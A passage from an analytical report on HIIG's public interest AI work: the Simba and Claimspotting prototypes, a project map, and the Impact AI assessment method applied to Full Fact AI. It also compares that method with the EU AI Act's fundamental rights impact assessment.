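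| Deliberation/co-design | Users can rate summaries, and HIIG invites inclusion experts to help improve the tool | The launch announcement describes no role for the target groups before release |
| Technical safeguards | HIIG warns of errors and links a dictionary | The web app collects all texts for research, and users may paste in private letters |
| Openness to validation | The code and HIIG's trained model are open | Meta has not published the data behind the original model |
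| Sustainability | A small model needs less energy than a large one | HIIG had no lasting source of money for hosting |

Simba is strongest on purpose and openness and weakest on participation. It would probably still pass by the standard that Züger and Asghari applied to Project Connect. But the conditions have no thresholds or weights, so applying them produces a list of strengths and weaknesses, not an overall verdict. That is enough for a team that wants to improve its own project, but not for a funder choosing between applicants. HIIG has since built the first five conditions into an audit, the Impact AI Method, as *Impact Matters! An Audit Method to Evaluate AI Projects* (2026) explains.

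### Spotting claims on Telegram

The other prototype, Claimspotting, helps fact-checkers monitor Telegram, a messaging service with large public channels. Fact-checkers cannot read everything there, so the software picks out statements that may contain misinformation. The fact-checkers still determine whether those statements are true.

Sami Nenno developed the tool during a doctorate on the subject. *Claimspotting. On the Role and Automation of Fact-checking* (Nenno, 2025) combines studies of what fact-checkers need with technical work. Nenno interviewed fact-checkers, analysed published fact-checks, and examined content flagged on Facebook. Nenno also evaluated the existing datasets for claim detection, created a new one, and developed a model that recognises the names of public figures and similar entities in text.

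The main difficulty is deciding what the software should look for. Earlier systems mostly searched for "checkworthy" claims, but in *Is checkworthiness generalizable?*, Nenno (2024) calls checkworthiness a notoriously vague concept that different groups understand differently. If the people who label the training examples disagree about what deserves checking, the model learns from inconsistent labels. Nenno's new dataset marks claims to truth instead. This category is broader because it includes claims that nobody would bother to check, but labellers should find it easier to agree on.

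This preparatory work examines users' needs more thoroughly than Simba's did and comes closer to meeting the co-design condition. However, there is no evidence yet that the finished tool helps, which would require data on how many relevant claims it misses, how many false alarms it raises, and whether fact-checkers work faster with it. HIIG planned to develop the application with several newsrooms and still lists it among the Lab's prototypes, but no newsroom is known to use it regularly. Nenno is now a postdoctoral researcher at the Technical University of Dresden and remains associated with HIIG.

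### A map of the field

To find out who else is building public interest AI, the group has kept a world map of projects on its website since December 2022. The map is based on a survey open to any project. Its entries include SeaClear, whose robots collect rubbish from the seabed while avoiding animals, and VFRAME, which analyses images from conflict zones for human rights groups.

Züger, Asghari and Lübbert (2025) later compiled a dataset, *Public Interest AI Projects 2024*. They asked their professional network for suggestions, checked each one against a minimal definition of public interest AI, and also ran structured Google searches. They sorted the projects by the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, while noting that these goals are not the same as the public interest.

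Both methods favour certain projects. A Berlin institute's contacts are likely to know more about European and academic work than about a municipal project in Indonesia, and Google searches tend to find projects with good websites in the language of the search. Projects that failed quietly are hard to find with either method. Another weakness of the map is that the projects describe themselves. Both resources are therefore useful for finding examples, but they cannot show how common such projects are, let alone how well they work.

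Züger and Asghari report that many projects never get beyond research or a prototype. They partly blame public funding, which often ends after a few years, when funders expect the market to take over. HIIG's own work fits this description. The institute released Simba in the last month of the ministry's grant and used the announcement to seek partners to help with hosting or development.

Some of the group's networking has continued. HIIG ran a fellowship from October 2023 that matched technical students with non-profits, and Züger founded a Public Interest AI Network with the FARI Institute in Brussels, according to HIIG's *Bio Theresa Züger*.

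### Advice to three ministries

HIIG's main advice to government in this field also addressed the funding problem. Civic Coding is an initiative of the federal ministries for the environment, labour and family affairs to support AI for the common good. The environment ministry commissioned HIIG to study what such projects need, and the results appeared in 2022.

*Civic Coding* (Züger, Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues) drew on 20 interviews with experts and ten case studies of technology projects with public aims. It concluded that the use of AI for the common good was still at a trial stage, and made 16 recommendations for supporting it long term. Interviews and case studies are a sensible way to learn what projects lack, but they are less suited to deciding how much public money the field deserves, since people who work in it have an interest in the answer.

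In 2023 the Civic Coding network opened an office to support projects. HIIG welcomed the office, but its opening is weak evidence that the ministries followed the study's advice, because Civic Coding existed before the study and may have planned the office anyway. The funding gap after the first grant remained in 2024, when Züger and Asghari described it in the special issue. The gap is a particular problem for public interest AI as HIIG defines it, because a project that survives by putting profit first no longer counts as public interest AI.

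## Impact AI: testing whether "AI for Good" systems do good

Organisations use systems labelled "AI for Good" to monitor biodiversity, track carbon emissions and counter disinformation. HIIG's Impact AI project, which began in 2025, examines whether such systems deliver the benefits their owners promise and what downsides they have.

The promises are hard to check, partly because many owners don't say clearly what good they intend to do. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) add that nobody evaluates the actual effects of many systems already in use.

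The harms of AI are easy to overlook. Generative AI, which produces text or images, tends to consume a lot of energy, water and minerals. Many of the data workers who train it and moderate content are poorly paid and under severe stress, as Züger told Döbereiner in *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple*. The rebound effect can also cancel out savings, for example when a company uses AI to save resources in one area and then expands and consumes more in another. Because such effects only become visible afterwards, Züger thinks researchers can judge individual projects but cannot easily add up the effects of AI as a whole.

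### Funding, partners and council

The Volkswagen Foundation is paying 1,799,900 euros for the project from January 2025 to December 2029, according to VolkswagenStiftung's *Evaluating the Impact of AI for sustainability and public interest*. That is about 360,000 euros a year, so the sum listed in HIIG's 2025 research report was probably one year's share. HIIG plans 15 case studies over the five years, which works out to about 120,000 euros each. Part of the grant pays for developing the method, but an assessment this thorough would probably still be too expensive for a small charity without outside funding.

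HIIG leads the research and has two partners. Greenpeace Germany contributes its knowledge of environmental issues. Economy for the Common Good (ECOnGOOD) already audits companies' contribution to the public interest, using its own matrix.

A council of 11 outside experts is meant to improve the method and discuss the results of all 15 cases. The members HIIG lists include Sasha Luccioni, who researches the environmental impact of AI, and Mophat Okinyi, who campaigns for the fair treatment of African tech workers. The council had little time to influence the first version of the method. Over the roughly eight months of development, the team held about six sessions with the two partners and one online session with the council.

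### Choosing the projects

HIIG and its partners initially looked for and approached suitable projects themselves. In October 2026 they opened the process to applicants for 2027. HIIG's *Call for Projects* invites charities, companies and research institutions to take part in a voluntary assessment and offers independent feedback in return. According to the project's web page, *Impact AI*, applicants must publicly claim to serve society or sustainability. Their system must already be in operation, which rules out prototypes, and must stay in use for at least another year.

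Participation is voluntary, so weak projects may stay away, since a team that suspects its system doesn't work has little reason to show outsiders its records. The requirement that a system stay in use for another year also excludes projects about to close, although studying these might best show why AI for Good fails. Züger said that the first two projects audited both belonged to established NGOs, whose projects are probably better run than average.

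Züger and colleagues hope that a larger set of comparable cases will support "more systematic demands for change". The fifteen projects that agreed to take part can reveal problems that others are likely to share, but not how common those problems are. HIIG could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many projects it approached and how many refused. Its published data collection on AI projects that aim to serve democracy would also allow a rough comparison between the participants and other projects.

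### Documents and interviews

According to the January 2026 paper, the assessors first read public material about the project, such as its website, research papers, news articles and social media posts. They ask the project's owners for detailed funding information, project reports, any earlier audits, and the technical documentation of models and datasets. They also interview independent experts in the project's field. They then drop or add interview questions to suit the case.

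The core of the method is four interviews, with 218 questions on 68 topics:

- *AI project governance* covers the project's goals, who makes decisions, and why the team chose AI.
- *AI project sustainability* covers the people affected, possible harms, working conditions and funding.
- *AI system facts* covers the model, its training data and how the team measures performance.
- *AI system sustainability* covers privacy, security, energy use, hardware, and whether others can reuse the model.

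An organisational lead answers the questions about the project, and a technical lead answers those about the system. The assessors ask, for example, whether the team considered solutions without AI, how affected people can complain, and whether others could adapt the system for mass surveillance. They also ask the team to imagine running the project with scarce money and natural resources.

This is a thorough way to find out how a project works, but all four core interviews are with its own staff. The assessors speak to users and other affected people only if they consider it necessary and relevant. Such interviews should be standard for projects that claim to benefit these people.

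### Checking the theory of change

In the governance interview, the assessors ask for the project's theory of change, meaning the steps by which its activities are supposed to produce the intended effect. For a fact-checking tool, the steps might be that the software finds a false claim, a fact-checker refutes it, a newspaper prints a correction, and readers end up better informed. The assessors also ask what the team counts as success, what got in the way, and whether there were unintended outcomes. They later judge whether the theory is convincing and, separately, whether there is evidence that the project achieved its aims.

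The separation matters because a plausible theory can be wrong. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written for the British government, defines impact evaluation as establishing whether, to what extent, how and why an intervention had its intended effects. Interviews are good for learning how and why, but much weaker for establishing whether and to what extent, which usually requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system. HIIG's assessors ask what role the AI played in the outcomes, but a project leader can usually give only an informed opinion.

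Züger and colleagues plan to add experiments on models and data where projects grant access. These would test the software's performance more rigorously but would not measure its effect on society.

### How the ratings work

The assessors transcribe the interviews and sort the statements by criterion, adding new categories for topics they did not expect. They then rate the project on each criterion using a five-point scale, shown as a traffic light from green to red. The January version has 32 criteria in six clusters:

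| Cluster | Criteria | Example of what assessors judge |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 7 | Whether convincing evidence shows that the project achieved its intended outcomes |
| Transparency and participation | 4 | Whether outsiders can check the project |
| Model and dataset facts | 4 | Whether the team has evaluated the model in enough detail |
| Social sustainability | 10 | Whether users choose freely to use the system |
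| Environmental sustainability | 4 | Whether the project sufficiently considers energy use and emissions |
| Economic sustainability | 3 | Whether the project is working to secure its future |

The results go into a matrix that arranges the criteria by stage in the life of an AI system, from planning through data and model to use. The matrix shows project owners where to improve, and people without technical training should be able to follow it. Like the conditions for public interest AI, it produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses. The paper describes no overall grade or weights, although it favours a model of sustainability in which the environment comes first.

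The wording of the criteria is a bigger problem. Only one of the 32 is directly about whether the project achieved its intended outcomes. Many others, including all four environmental criteria, concern what the team has considered or documented. A team that carefully considers the environmental impact of a system that uses a lot of energy could therefore get a better rating than one that runs a small, efficient model without considering its impact. This makes the ratings better evidence of how responsibly a team works than of how much good its system does.

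They also depend on the assessors. Words such as "convincing", "sufficient" and "appropriate" leave room for judgement, and some of the interview questions are slanted. One is whether AI systems "inherently built on practices of extraction and exploitative working conditions" could ever be in the public interest. The question presupposes a contested claim about AI, and a team that disputes the claim may seem unreflective.

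To make ratings more consistent, Züger and colleagues plan to describe a best and a worst case for each option on the scale. HIIG could test consistency directly by having two teams rate the same project separately. It will have an opportunity in 2027, when a fellowship will train people from journalism, companies, public institutions and other fields to apply the method to a real system.

### From audit to impact assessment

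The method changed during 2026. In January, Züger and two colleagues called it an audit method, defining an audit as an independent assessment aimed at accountability. In a later discussion paper, they called it "a holistic impact assessment for running AI projects". HIIG now describes it as having seven steps and 25 criteria, down from 32 criteria in January.

The basis of the criteria has also changed. The January version drew on a wide range of academic work, standards and guidelines, including 19 sustainability criteria by Friederike Rohde and colleagues. In the interview with Döbereiner, Züger said that the criteria were inspired by the UN's principles for its own use of AI. Those principles cover, among other things, whether a system is necessary, whether people oversee it, and whether it discriminates. This gives the assessment more authority with organisations that already recognise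 the UN principles.

HIIG has also relaxed its rule about who carries out assessments. The January paper describes an external audit, but HIIG now says that outsiders conduct each assessment "or are at least involved in it", and it offers the complete method free to organisations that want to use it themselves. That will help the method spread, but an assessment done largely by a project's own staff deserves less trust than one by HIIG, even if both use the same criteria.

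"Audit" suggests a check of legal compliance, which the method was never meant to provide. The new name avoids that misunderstanding but can cause another, because many people expect an impact assessment to take place before a system goes into use. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, for instance, offers a toolkit for such advance assessments, which many jurisdictions now require. HIIG assesses systems after they go into use, when there are real effects to examine.

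Repeated revision also makes cases harder to compare. Züger and colleagues argued in January that audits of different projects were comparable because most questions and all the criteria stayed the same. But HIIG intends to refine the method with every case study, and the number of criteria has already changed. HIIG would have to rate the early cases again to compare them with later ones.

### Energy data and the AIMS templates

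The assessors ask the technical lead what hardware the system runs on, how the team measures energy use and emissions, and what will happen to the equipment afterwards. A team that runs its own model can estimate its footprint with free tools such as CodeCarbon. But if it uses a commercial model hosted elsewhere, it depends on the supplier for the figures, which the supplier may not disclose.

Without the figures, the method gives assessors no way to judge how much energy the system uses, though they can still rate how carefully the team considers its energy use.

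In 2026 Laura State, Züger and Lena Winter published the AIMS templates for documenting an AI system's social, environmental and economic sustainability. Developers already have model cards, which describe a model's intended use and performance, and datasheets, which record where a dataset came from. Züger and colleagues used both when they wrote their interview questions, but had no single framework for the environmental questions. The templates seem intended to fill that gap.

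Projects that take part in an assessment receive a technical overview of their system, model and data as a PDF and a machine-readable CSV file. If many projects used the same template, researchers could compare them without repeating every interview. Suppliers could still withhold their energy figures, but an empty field would at least show that they were missing.

### The first case: Full Fact AI

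HIIG's first three case studies are about democracy. The first published assessment covers Full Fact AI, a tool from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. In the report, Züger, State and Winter describe the tool's strengths and areas for improvement, and make recommendations.

Full Fact AI monitors the media for claims by politicians and journalists that may be worth checking, much as HIIG's Claimspotting does for Telegram. Full Fact's software scores each claim by how likely it is to be worth a fact-checker's time. Every morning it lists the highest-scoring claims by topic, according to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers*. People then decide whether a claim is true. Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work* adds that people write all its fact checks and that at least two senior colleagues review each one.

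Full Fact's own publications give a good idea of which of HIIG's January criteria suit the tool. The case for using AI is strong, because no team of people could follow so much media coverage. Human oversight is strong too, because a mistaken score wastes a fact-checker's time but does not itself label anything false. A low score for an important false claim is a less visible error, because nobody may ever look at the claim.

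Evidence of impact is harder to find. More than 45 organisations in 30 countries have used the software, which is good evidence of demand but does not show that the public is better informed. Full Fact's best example concerns a misreported study on prostate cancer screening. The tool alerted a fact-checker to the story, who contacted the study's author. The author corrected the report and contacted a newspaper, which also published a correction.

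In this case the theory of change worked, at least as far as the correction. But the software did only the first step, and a fact-checker might have noticed the story anyway. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* likewise attributes the organisation's successes to a combination of expertise, AI tools and requests for corrections. That is probably accurate, and the combination makes the tool's own contribution hard to isolate. A fairer test would have some fact-checkers work with the tool and others without it on the same coverage, and compare how many important claims each group found and how quickly.

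Full Fact charges other organisations a licence fee to use the tool. News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI* explains that the rest of its income comes from donations, philanthropic organisations and payments from Meta for fact-checking on its platforms. Changes in tech companies' funding have made the fact-checking sector less secure. Licence fees help keep the project going, which counts in its favour under HIIG's economic criteria, but those criteria also favour making models available for others to use, and charging a fee works against that.

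The energy question has also become harder to answer. Full Fact has used machine learning since 2016, and News Machines describes a system that now combines older techniques with generative AI. If an outside supplier provides the generative model, Full Fact may not know how much energy its share of the computing uses.

On 3 December 2026, the Full Fact report was the only assessment on HIIG's project page. The team had also audited an NGO's project on how people form democratic opinions, and Züger said the next case would come from the digitalisation of public administration. At the planned rate of about three assessments a year, HIIG would have completed six by the end of 2026. It may well catch up now that the method exists, but one published case is too few to show whether the ratings distinguish good projects from bad ones.

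### How it differs from the AI Act's assessment

The EU AI Act has its own impact assessment, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies and private providers of public services will have to carry it out before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. So will organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The duty begins on 2 December 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*).

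The organisation that wants to use the system does this assessment itself and must notify a public authority of the results. HIIG's assessment takes place after a system is in use, involves outsiders, and has no legal force. The legal assessment is about risks to people's rights, whereas HIIG also examines environmental harm and whether the promised benefits materialised.

The method for carrying out the legal assessment is still partly unsettled. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) is a note with advice for EU-funded researchers, but it is not official EU guidance. Rijo describes a method for such researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels. It does not average across rights, so good results on the others cannot hide a serious harm to one right.

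Many AI for Good projects will never need the legal assessment, because their systems are not high-risk under the Act. A voluntary check such as HIIG's may be the only outside scrutiny these projects get. When a project undergoes both, HIIG's assessors could check which of the harms predicted in the legal assessment occurred.
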